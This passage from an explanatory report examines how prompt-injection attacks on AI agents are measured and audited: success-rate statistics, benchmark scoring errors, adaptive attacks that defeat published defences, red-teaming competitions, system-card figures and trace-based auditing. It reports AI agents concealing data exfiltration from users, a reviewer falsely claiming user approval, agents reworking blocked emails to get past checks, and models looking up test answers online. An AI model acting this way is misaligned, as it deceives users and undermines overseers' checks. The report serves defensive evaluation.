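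Some tasks are often more vulnerable than others, and the formula then overestimates the average chance of at least one success. In the invented log, 10% of attempts succeed, so the formula predicts a success within ten attempts on 65% of tasks. The actual figure is 30%, because the successes cluster on a few vulnerable tasks. In the extreme case, if an agent always falls for an attack on one task in a hundred and never on the rest, the average success rate stays at 1% however many times the attacker tries.

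Published results show the same pattern. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in which a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the fifteen-attempt rate would have been about 38%. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen, compared with about 3% for fifteen independent attempts.

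CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested repeated attacks. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would have raised the rate to 82%, so some attacks must have kept failing.

Averages can also hide which attacks are worth repeating. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.5% against GPT-5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in a larger repeat of two scenarios, Opus revealed a secret from its session in 30 of 60 attempts and accepted a forged claim of authority in none of 60. An attacker who knew this would choose the first attack and probably succeed within a few tries.

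The independence assumption can also fail in the attacker's favour. An attacker who learns from each failure may become more likely to succeed with every attempt, and the formula would then underestimate the danger.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the evaluator can just rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence. More generally, zero successes in n independent trials give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the true rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

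Many published attack success rates of zero come from small numbers of attacks. In Shaw's tests, one defence let through none of 43 attacks, and the 95% interval for the success rate extended to 8.2%. Russinovich reports that none of 141 attacks in one category succeeded, with an upper limit of 2.7%. Both limits are slightly higher than 3/n, where n is the number of attacks, because the papers use two-sided intervals, which assign part of the 5% error probability to the lower end.

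The 300 trials also have to be independent. If an evaluator uses ten attack texts thirty times each, the result is weak evidence of how well an eleventh would work. Success can depend on an attack's wording. When Russinovich tested Google's Gemma 4 with CounterSteer, 2 of 52 attempts to manipulate an argument succeeded, and both used the same wording.

The calculation also does not apply to attackers who are better than those in the test. Willison (2026) commented on a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed. For attempts of the same kind, 3/n gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate. Willison still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

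### When the checker is wrong

These calculations assume that the software scored every run correctly. One common error is to count inaction as resistance. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials in which no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded with AgentDojo's default instructions. The researchers inspected some of the runs and found that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left out details. They then told the agent it had enough information to act, so that the test would measure resistance rather than hesitation.

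Russinovich points out that a check of the final state can't distinguish an agent that refused the attack from one that was carrying it out when it reached its output limit, so the paper treats its compromise rates as lower bounds. It also rejects any version of the defence that makes the model more often fail to act on ordinary tasks. PIGuard, one of the filters in the comparison, let through only 1.1% of attacks on gpt-oss-20b, but the agent completed only about a tenth of the user tasks under attack.

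Sometimes the attack never reaches the agent. The benchmark that Shaw audited failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attack texts but still counted every run as an attack. This error and the scoring by tool name produced a success rate of 62.8% against a small Llama model. After Shaw fixed the errors, the model read the hostile text in 41 of 43 runs and never obeyed it. Shaw also found a model that couldn't make valid tool calls on ten trivial tasks, and recorded its security as unmeasurable instead of good. The audit covered only one benchmark with five tools, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

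A checker can also miss side effects. AgentDojo's attack check tests only whether the agent achieved the attack goal its designers specified. If an injection asks the agent to transfer money and the agent reveals the account balance instead, the check does not count the attack as a success. The agent's own report can't replace a check, because it may omit what the attack made the agent do. In the one successful attack on GPT-5.6 Terra in Shaw's tests, the agent sent data to the attacker and told the user only that the task was complete.

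Faulty tasks can distort both security and utility scores. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo injections overwrote information that the user's task required, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attack. One Slack check also required the recipient to have exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message plus another one failed. Fixing such problems raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also found bugs in the tasks and fixed some of them in *AgentDojo-Inspect*. The original project has adopted most of these fixes, so results from different versions may not be comparable.

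The errors in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, were much larger. It counted an attack as successful when the agent used a hostile tool, but it forced hostile tools into the set the agent was about to use. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The benchmark's utility score was also flawed. It was based on which tools the agent called, not whether it used them sensibly, so a Llama model got a perfect score by calling every available tool.

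Several audits found errors by reading transcripts of agents' test runs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which the UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts. One model had refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting the refusal as its answer. Researchers on another 2025 project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, collected 21,730 runs and found that one agent's setup leaked test data. CAISI read runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and found that GPT-5 had solved some by looking up the answers online.

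These audits mostly concern tests of ability, where refusals make a model look worse. Developers have less reason to investigate refusals in injection tests, because those refusals make the model look safer.

Auditors also need to separate an agent's mistakes from a task's faults. For programming tasks, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) has its auditor judge whether a competent developer who had read only the instructions could reliably pass. If not, the task is at fault, even if the agent also made mistakes.

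The errors an audit can find depend on which runs the auditors read. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, looking for checker errors and broken tasks. The audit could find successes that the checkers had missed, but not failures that they had scored as successes. Similarly, in injection tests, auditors who reread only the runs scored as successful attacks may find false alarms, but they have to read the runs scored as safe to find attacks that the checker missed.

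## Fixed and adaptive attackers

Some evaluators run the same list of attacks against every agent they test. Others let the attacker study the defence and revise the attack based on the results. A defence can stop every attack on a list and still do little against an attacker who adapts to it. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the evaluator says how strong the attacker was.

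### What makes an attacker strong

Attackers differ in what they know, what feedback they get and how often they can try. The office assistant's weakest attacker might be a stranger who copies an old attack from a website and emails it once. A stronger one might buy the same product, fill a mailbox with invented customers and test a thousand emails there before sending the best one to the company. Either way, the company would receive one hostile email, so limiting how much mail a stranger can send it would not limit how many attacks the stronger attacker can test.

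*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers by their access to the model. Some have white-box access to its internals, some see only the scores it gives to possible outputs, and some see only the final output. Scores help attackers because they can show that a failed attack came close. A stranger who emails the office assistant may get even less than the final output, because they see only whether a reply arrives and what it contains.

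A fixed test also estimates the average probability that a text on its list succeeds against a particular agent, while an adaptive attacker looks for the text most likely to succeed. The average over a thousand texts could be 0.1% even if some text outside the list works nearly every time. The list is usually older than the defence, so the designers may have tuned the defence on similar attacks.

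Most defences have been tested only against fixed attacks. In their February 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated methods to search for effective attack texts, but researchers still tested defences mainly on templates, most of them handwritten. The survey covers papers up to October 2025, so it leaves out newer work such as *Trident*, which included a search tuned against its own defence.

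### Twelve published defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They kept the test set-up from each original paper but replaced the attacker. For each defence, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work, adapted it and ran it with plenty of computing power. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Because software that scores attacks can be fooled, they checked the successful attacks by hand.

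Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences. The table shows the automated results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Over 95% |
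| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| Melon | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

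With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rates had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Melon's two figures show how much an attacker can gain from knowing the defence. Melon had also blocked nearly every attempt in AgentPI to make the agent call an unauthorised tool, but those attacks did not adapt to the defence.

People did better than the automated search. On a subset of scenarios and defences, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants succeeded every time. The human result means that at least one person in a large group broke each scenario, so it doesn't show how often a typical participant would succeed.

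The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the original papers used different benchmarks. They also show little about the resources an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large resources, and they would not count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. That is the right standard for a defence that is claimed to stop a determined attacker. But a defence that forced every attacker to work for a day on each company would probably protect the office assistant from most of the people who might attack it.

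The search against the filters also received each filter's confidence score. The company wouldn't give an outsider that score, but the outsider could get it by running a copy of any published filter. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

The results for MetaSecAlign resemble earlier ones for image classifiers, which quickly failed against new attacks when trained on a fixed set. Training made the classifiers meaningfully robust only when developers searched for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for. OpenAI's automated attacker follows this more promising approach by continually producing new injections for the agent to train on. Its success would still depend on how closely real attacks resemble the ones it finds.

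### The US government's hijacking tests

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, compares fixed and new attacks on one agent. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. It used AgentDojo to test an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

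CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks. Because an attack might work only on the tasks used to develop it, they tested the attacks on office tasks they had held back. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company's set-up.

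The model is now old, so 81% is not an estimate for current agents. But the measured rate rose more than sevenfold with the same agent and benchmark, so the 11% mostly reflected weak attacks.

The increase from 57% to 80% that CAISI found with repeated attempts comes from a separate experiment, in which staff tried the same attacks 25 times each without adapting them. The averages cover five attacker goals of very different importance, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. Attackers often succeeded in getting the agent to run a malicious program, which could let them do almost anything else on the machine. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would do great damage. CAISI therefore recommends looking at the results for each goal as well as the average.

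### Public competitions

A small group of government testers can try only a limited number of attacks, so developers and governments have also sponsored competitions open to anyone. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, hosts the largest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a Gray Swan competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked agents that used simulated tools and ran on 22 models whose names they could not see. They could attack through the chat or through material the agent read, so the results mix direct and indirect injection.

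A later competition covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Each of the 41 scenarios had a user task, a place where the attacker could write, and a harmful action related to the task. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it. An attack that emptied the user's account would therefore usually have counted as a failure if the agent mentioned doing so.

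Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include many attempts that participants abandoned after seeing the agent's response. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts across all models. The gap between the best and worst models is probably real, although the organisers left step-by-step reasoning on for Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched it off for most other models.

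Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because the attackers had unusual advantages. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. But the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, and the attacks usually had to stay hidden. A skilled attacker who didn't mind being noticed might well succeed against Opus 4.5 more than 0.5% of the time.

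For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants evidently had not run out of working attacks, even against the most robust models. Some kinds of attack also worked on many models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that had beaten a robust model were especially likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse was not true. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on a robust model and try them on an agent they have never tested. Evaluators who test a robust model with attacks collected from weaker ones are giving it an easy test.

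Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026 with newer models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan has also begun a three-week public bounty, sponsored by Reflection and other developers, for injections against production harnesses. The bounty should produce better evidence about products than earlier rounds did, because a test of the model alone would miss protections that the harness adds, or weaknesses, as in the relabelling attacks.

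### Injection figures in system cards

Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of indirect injection. In one, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, failed on 99.79% of queries against Astra, compared with 96.23% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks it had selected from competitions in early 2026.

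Anthropic breaks its results down by the agent's task. VentureBeat quotes figures for coding and computer use from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes a coding result from the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are two versions of one model. The table shows OpenAI's first result as an attack success rate, converted from the original figure. It also includes the competition result for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does not come from a system card.

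| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks, with safeguards | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's selected attacks | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
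| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Competition participants | Average per attempt | 8.5% |

Some of these figures can be compared. The two results for Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts differ only in the safeguards, which reduced the success rate by 21.5 percentage points but left it above 50%. The 0.41% is comparable with the 2.09% that Digital Applied gives for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same test. GPT-6 Astra clearly did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's attacks, though if Sol ran without safeguards, some of the improvement may come from safeguards rather than the model.

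The two 8.5% figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-6 Astra's is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts against Gemini had been independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would have been about 74%. The attacks also differed, since the participants were still experimenting, whereas Gray Swan had selected its 1,810 attacks in advance.

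The 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra also cannot be compared with the 0.41% for Fable 5, because the tests used different attackers and tasks. If the 0.41% is a share of attempts rather than of scenarios, and every scenario is equally vulnerable, an attacker with 200 independent tries would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

Reported rates can differ even for the same model and number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate over 15 attempts is 27.0% in OpenAI's card but 20.0% in the figures Schneier quoted. The selection of attacks or the safeguards could explain the difference.

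Failure rates also depend on the type of injection. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in OpenAI's tests but failed about 20 times as often against indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the previous generation also failed more often against indirect attacks. For a company whose agent reads strangers' mail, the relevant figure is the one for indirect attacks.

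A less obvious limitation of Gray Swan's benchmark is that people adapted its attacks only to the models available in early 2026. The attacks were therefore a fixed list for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. After the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models. If they did the same in 2026, developers may have trained newer models on attacks much like those in the benchmark.

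The same caution applies to Anthropic's results. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark. In September, it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection. The September card also states that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. That finding comes from a general behavioural audit, not an injection test, but the email that OpenAI described in March 2026 relied on such a claim.

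OpenAI's own attacker, GPT-Red, can respond to the model, so it is a better test in one respect. But OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the 99.79% may partly reflect learned resistance to this particular attacker. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI addressed this problem by generating half the prompts with an attacker it had not used in training. The card doesn't describe a similar split for prompt injection.

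People who repeat a figure can also leave out the conditions it applies to. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) states that sophisticated attacks now succeed about half the time, but OpenAI's figure was for one email and one user request.

### Rates and guarantees

Security researchers disagree about how reassuring a low attack success rate is. Some see prompt injection as similar to fraud, which banks reduce but never eliminate. OpenAI takes roughly this position when it compares injections to online scams. Suppose strangers send the office assistant a thousand hostile emails a year, about as effective as GPT-Red's attacks. About 38 would succeed at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, and about two at GPT-6 Astra's. If each success means an embarrassing reply to a customer, the newer model has removed most of the problem.

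Willison and others who want a guarantee object that a determined attacker will test emails in private and send whichever ones work to every company that uses the product, rather than sending average ones. And if one success leaks the whole customer table, two successes a year are nearly as bad as 38. Nasr and colleagues partly support this objection, arguing that no experiment can prove a defence robust and that an evaluator can at most try hard to break it and fail.

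Those who rely on attack success rates can answer that the available guarantees are narrow. CaMeL's guarantee, for example, doesn't cover false data, and agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL. Most real attackers are not determined, and they face obstacles that competition participants don't, since a failed attack may alert the company. Companies choosing a model today also need a way to compare models, which is partly why CAISI recommends competitions and benchmarks.

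The best counterargument is that a narrow guarantee still holds against attacks nobody has thought of. If the software lets the office assistant write only to the address on file, no email can make it send the customer table to a new address, however many times the attacker rehearses. Even a measured attack success rate of zero can't support that claim. Rehearsal also weakens the argument that failed attempts alert the company, because those failures happen where the company can't see them.

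For serious and irreversible harms, the case for guarantees seems much stronger. The disagreement is mostly about what a test can establish, and the retests by Nasr and colleagues and CAISI show how far the measured attack success rate can rise when only the attacker changes. But no current guarantee would stop a hostile email from making the assistant give the employee a false summary. For that kind of harm, a company can only choose a model that resists well, preferably judged by recent attacks from people trying to break it, and have the employee check anything important against the original email.

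## What a trace records and what can be decided from it

Attack success rates estimate how often an agent fails in tests, but they don't show why it took a particular action. Suppose the office assistant has emailed a customer's record to an outside address that doesn't belong to that customer. A stranger's email may have contained instructions to send it, the model may have confused two customers, or the employee may have asked for it. The assistant may also have tried again after a check blocked its first attempt. The company would respond differently in each case, but it can tell them apart only if the harness recorded the relevant details at the time.

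### Traces and other records

The final answer is the message the employee sees when the loop ends. Here it might only report that the overnight mail is done, which fits all four explanations. The transcript adds the messages, tool calls and tool results that passed through the model, so it contains the send-mail call and the text of every email the assistant read. It may leave out other details, such as whether a reviewer approved the call, which permissions were in force, which harness version was running, and whether the sent email arrived. A trace includes the transcript and records of these other details.

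An application log records what the software did, but usually not the content that the model read. The log of the OpenShell sandbox, described in NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*, covers network connections, process starts and stops, file access decisions, and configuration changes. Such a log could confirm that the assistant's computer contacted the mail server at 9:14, but it wouldn't show which email the assistant had just read.

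A provenance graph connects the items in a trace. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues build it from artifacts, such as an email or the recipient field of a message, and events, such as a tool call. Links between them show, for example, that a call used an email or that one text derives from another. The order of events doesn't count as a link, since a step can be unrelated to the one before it. A flat log can show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model.

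Many agents also write out their reasoning before each call. This text is part of the transcript if the harness saves it, but it is only the model's own account of what it is doing.

### Influence and justification

When people ask why an agent acted, they may want to know what influenced the action or what justified it, which Wang and colleagues treat as separate questions. Something influenced the action if the agent would have acted differently without it, and justified the action if it gives a good reason for acting that way, whether or not the agent used that reason.

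Suppose a customer's accountant emails to ask for an invoice, and the assistant sends it. The customer's record contains written permission for the accountant to receive invoices, but the assistant never opened the record. The permission justified sending the invoice, but the assistant acted on the accountant's request, which had no authority of its own. An auditor who looked only for a justification would pass this run and miss that the assistant might have sent the invoice to anyone who asked.

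Wang and colleagues also distinguish records by how they were produced. The harness can directly observe that a call took place and what it returned. A person or a model infers other links afterwards. The weakest are the agent's own declarations, such as a citation.

An auditor usually has to infer whether a suspect email influenced an agent's action. To establish this, the auditor can replay the run without the email, preferably several times because a model's output varies, or use a system that tracked the flow of information while the agent ran. To decide whether the evidence justified the action, someone has to compare the content of the evidence with the action. A developer with a limited budget should therefore log each step and spend the rest on ways to replay runs and a consistent procedure for judging evidence. Recording every token would cost more and still provide neither. Wang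 and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain of provenance, so there is little evidence of how well current systems reconstruct it.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what a record must provide before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Such a verdict states what the agent did, in what context, whether this complied with a given policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part depends on a condition:

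1. The auditor can recover every action that matters to the policy. A log that lists each send-mail call but omits the recipients and bodies covers all the actions, but the auditor can't reconstruct any of them.
2. The record covers the whole run, including retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases it covers and the amount missing, because one missing phase could contain a single step or a thousand.
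3. A program can check the policy against the record.
4. The record traces responsibility from the component that acted back to the person who started the task. For the office assistant, this chain might run from the send-mail tool through a separate email agent to the employee.
5. The evidence is intact. Nian and colleagues rank records by how well they are protected, from ones that anyone can silently edit to digitally signed ones.

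The second condition is hard to verify. If a record contains no approval, either nobody approved the email or the harness failed to record the approval. Markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian and colleagues consider this an open problem. They also leave each operator to set the scores a system needs to count as auditable, and give no guidance on how to choose them.

Meeting most of these conditions may add little delay. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program from their own group that checks tool calls before they run. It records the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis only partly met the fourth condition, because it recorded which component made the call but not the full chain of delegation. The group has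 not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed system.

### How one missing field makes a policy undecidable

Suppose the assistant may send customer data outside the company only after an employee approves the message. An auditor checking this rule can find that the assistant complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that under a simple condition, the record is always insufficient.

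Let F be the set of fields the rule requires, such as the recipient, the kind of data and the approval. Consider all the steps whose records could help decide the rule. If a field in F is missing from the record of every one of these steps, the rule is undecidable. The proof is short:

- To decide the rule, the auditor needs the combined records of those steps to contain every field in F.
- A field that is missing from each record is also missing from the combination.
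- The auditor therefore can't decide the rule.

Logging more events doesn't help if they all lack a field needed to check the rule. The harness could record ten million emails with their recipients and full text, but without a record of approvals, neither the company nor a critic could show whether the rule had been kept. If six of the company's ten rules depended on approvals, leaving out that field would reduce the share of decidable rules from 100% to 40%. Later analysis can't restore the field unless the information survives elsewhere, such as in a message from the employee.

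The proposition is too strict for some rules. If the company required approval only for emails to addresses other than the customer's own, an email to the customer's address would comply even if the trace had no record of approvals. The proof excludes such cases because it assumes that every required field is necessary in every run. Even a trace with all the fields may not be enough to decide whether a run complied, since the harness may have recorded the approval of one email but not of another.

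Nian and colleagues limit the proposition to rules that a program can check. Their framework excludes a ban on revealing anything that could identify a customer, because whether an output breaks that ban depends on what a reader could infer from it.

### Four explanations for one email

In the misdirected customer record case, the send-mail call could look the same under all four explanations, and the evidence for telling them apart is elsewhere in the trace.

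| Explanation | What the trace would show | Fields the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | A stranger's email asked for the record, and the employee never did | Full tool results, their sources, and the origin of the recipient's address |
| Model error | Nobody asked for this record, and the assistant looked up a customer with a similar name | Arguments and results of each record lookup |
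| User's request | The employee asked the assistant to send this record to this address | The employee's messages and proof of where they came from |
| Retry after a block | A check rejected an earlier version, and the assistant changed it and tried again | Rejected calls, reasons for rejection, later changes and approvals |

The second row is an example of what *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls harmful misoperation. Without any attacker involved, the agent turns an unclear goal into an action the user didn't intend.

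A retry can accompany any of the other three. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent changes the content, and a person approves the second attempt. If the record contains only the database query and the final email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the check. The auditor could probably tell from the changes between the two emails. For example, the office assistant might have removed the home address that triggered the block, or it might have moved the address into an attachment.

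Some cases remain difficult even with a full trace. Suppose a stranger emails an ordinary question about delivery times, and the assistant replies with another customer's record. The leak would not occur in a replay without the email, but the same would be true if the email had contained an injection. The replay shows only that the email influenced the assistant, so the auditor still has to read the email to see whether the sender asked for the record.

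### OpenTelemetry and Inspect

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its own operations. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the record of a tool call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define the record of an agent's run. Both were still in development in April 2026. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project has since moved the conventions to their own repository, so newer versions may differ.

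Under the April conventions, software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and may be sensitive. Recording tool arguments and results is also optional. A company that kept the defaults could learn that the office assistant had called the send-mail tool fourteen times, but not who received the emails.

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) evaluation software, so its logs describe tests rather than daily office work. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the fields in these logs, and the table compares them with the fields in OpenTelemetry's records of tool calls and agent runs.

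| Information | OpenTelemetry, April 2026 | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | Recommended | Included |
| Tool arguments and results | Optional | Included |
| Messages the model received | Optional | Included |
| Definitions of all available tools | Optional | Included |
| Approver, decision and explanation | No field | Included |
| Origin of each argument | No field | No field |
| Permissions in force | No field | No field |

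Inspect comes much closer to recording what an auditor needs, partly because evaluators seldom have real customers' privacy to protect. It also has an event for custom data, where developers could store permissions and origins. Auditors would then have to learn each developer's format.

Inspect's `retries` field is easy to misread because it counts repeated requests to the model provider, not new attempts at a blocked action. To find those attempts, an auditor would have to look for a rejection followed by another call. Inspect also cuts the recorded input and output of sandbox commands to 100 lines, so hostile text in a long file may be missing from that part of the log.

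A log can also be incomplete even when its format has the right fields. The recovery command in UK AISI's *inspect log* can optionally leave out the event transcript when it restores the log of a crashed run. UK AISI's release notes include a fix to stop agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording.

### The fields each threat requires

To identify an injection, the auditor needs the text that reached the model, its source and the tool calls that followed. Inspect records the text in the model's `input` and the tool's `result`, and the later calls in the tool's `arguments`. OpenTelemetry's equivalents are `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` and `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, all of which are optional. Neither format links an argument to the text it came from, such as an email, so the auditor has to infer the link.

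To check for attacks through tool descriptions, which *MCPTox* tested, an auditor also needs the definitions of every tool the model could see, including any it never called. Inspect stores these in the `tools` field of each model call. OpenTelemetry has a field for them, `gen_ai.tool.definitions`, but recommends leaving it empty by default because the definitions can be large. With the default settings, an auditor could therefore miss the hostile text.

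False tool outputs are harder to identify from the text alone. The auditor needs to know what the tool returned and who could have written it, and needs other evidence to compare it with. OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.data_source.id` identifies a database but not the author of an entry. The false cancellation from the web form would have the same ID as a genuine note from staff.

Wang and colleagues include links that mark when two items contradict each other and when new evidence invalidates an older item. Someone has to judge the content before adding either link, and the trace may contain nothing that contradicts the false note. The company may have to ask the customer whether they really cancelled.

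For permission escalation, the important fields concern authority. Inspect's `approver`, `decision` and `explanation` would show who approved an action and why. But when Codex's reviewer approved the dangerous server, it gave the false explanation that the user had approved it. To detect this, the auditor would need the authority level at which the request first entered the agent and the level the harness later gave it. In Nian and colleagues' model of a trace, each step's context can include its approval state and the chain of callers, which would help show where the request came from.

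Identifying excessive permissions and overreach also requires a record of what the agent was allowed to do at the time. HarnessAudit could count violations because it listed which records were off limits. Without such a list, a trace would show that the office assistant opened a file, but not whether it should have.

### How well AgentTracer finds the source of an attack

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, tested whether software can trace a harmful tool call back to an injection. An auditor who already knows that the office assistant sent the wrong email would give that call to AgentTracer, which works roughly as follows:

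1. It finds the user request that led up to the call and sets aside the rest of the log.
2. A language model reads the agent's written reasoning to work out what each call relied on. AgentTracer matches these decisions to successful calls and joins them into a graph.
3. It expands the user's request into a description of what the user authorised, including necessary steps such as finding a file before sending it. It then marks calls that fall outside this description.
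4. Starting from the harmful call, it follows the marked calls backwards. If the path begins with outside content, AgentTracer reports an injection and the line of the log where the content entered.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on logs that mixed successful attacks with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. Across 600 attacks from two benchmarks, it found the exact entry point 94.2% of the time. On average, it recovered 90.3% of an attack's tool calls, and 93.6% of the calls it reported belonged to the attack.

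| Method | Entry point found (%) | Attack calls recovered (%) | Reported calls that belonged to the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reading the logs directly | 70.0 | 46.2 | 51.0 |
| AuthGraph | 68.0 | 88.3 | 75.4 |
| AgentArmor | 76.0 | 94.1 | 53.6 |
| AgentTracer | 94.0 | 88.1 | 93.2 |

AgentArmor recovered slightly more of each attack, but nearly half the calls it reported were unrelated. The researchers had to rebuild some of the competing methods from published descriptions, so the originals might do better.

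The conditions favoured all the methods because every attack had succeeded, the auditor knew which call was harmful, and the attacker could not alter the logs. AuthGraph detected all 100 attacks, but a program that labelled every case an injection would have done the same. Yao and colleagues don't report how often AgentTracer mistakes a model error for an attack, which a company investigating a leaked record would also want to know.

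The researchers' closest test used 100 logs without injections. AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links between steps, or 3.5%. The researchers had excluded another 25 links where the agent had departed from the user's request, so such departures were fairly common without an attack. If the assistant misread a harmless email and sent the wrong record, AgentTracer could report an injection under the rule in step 4, because the path would begin with outside content.

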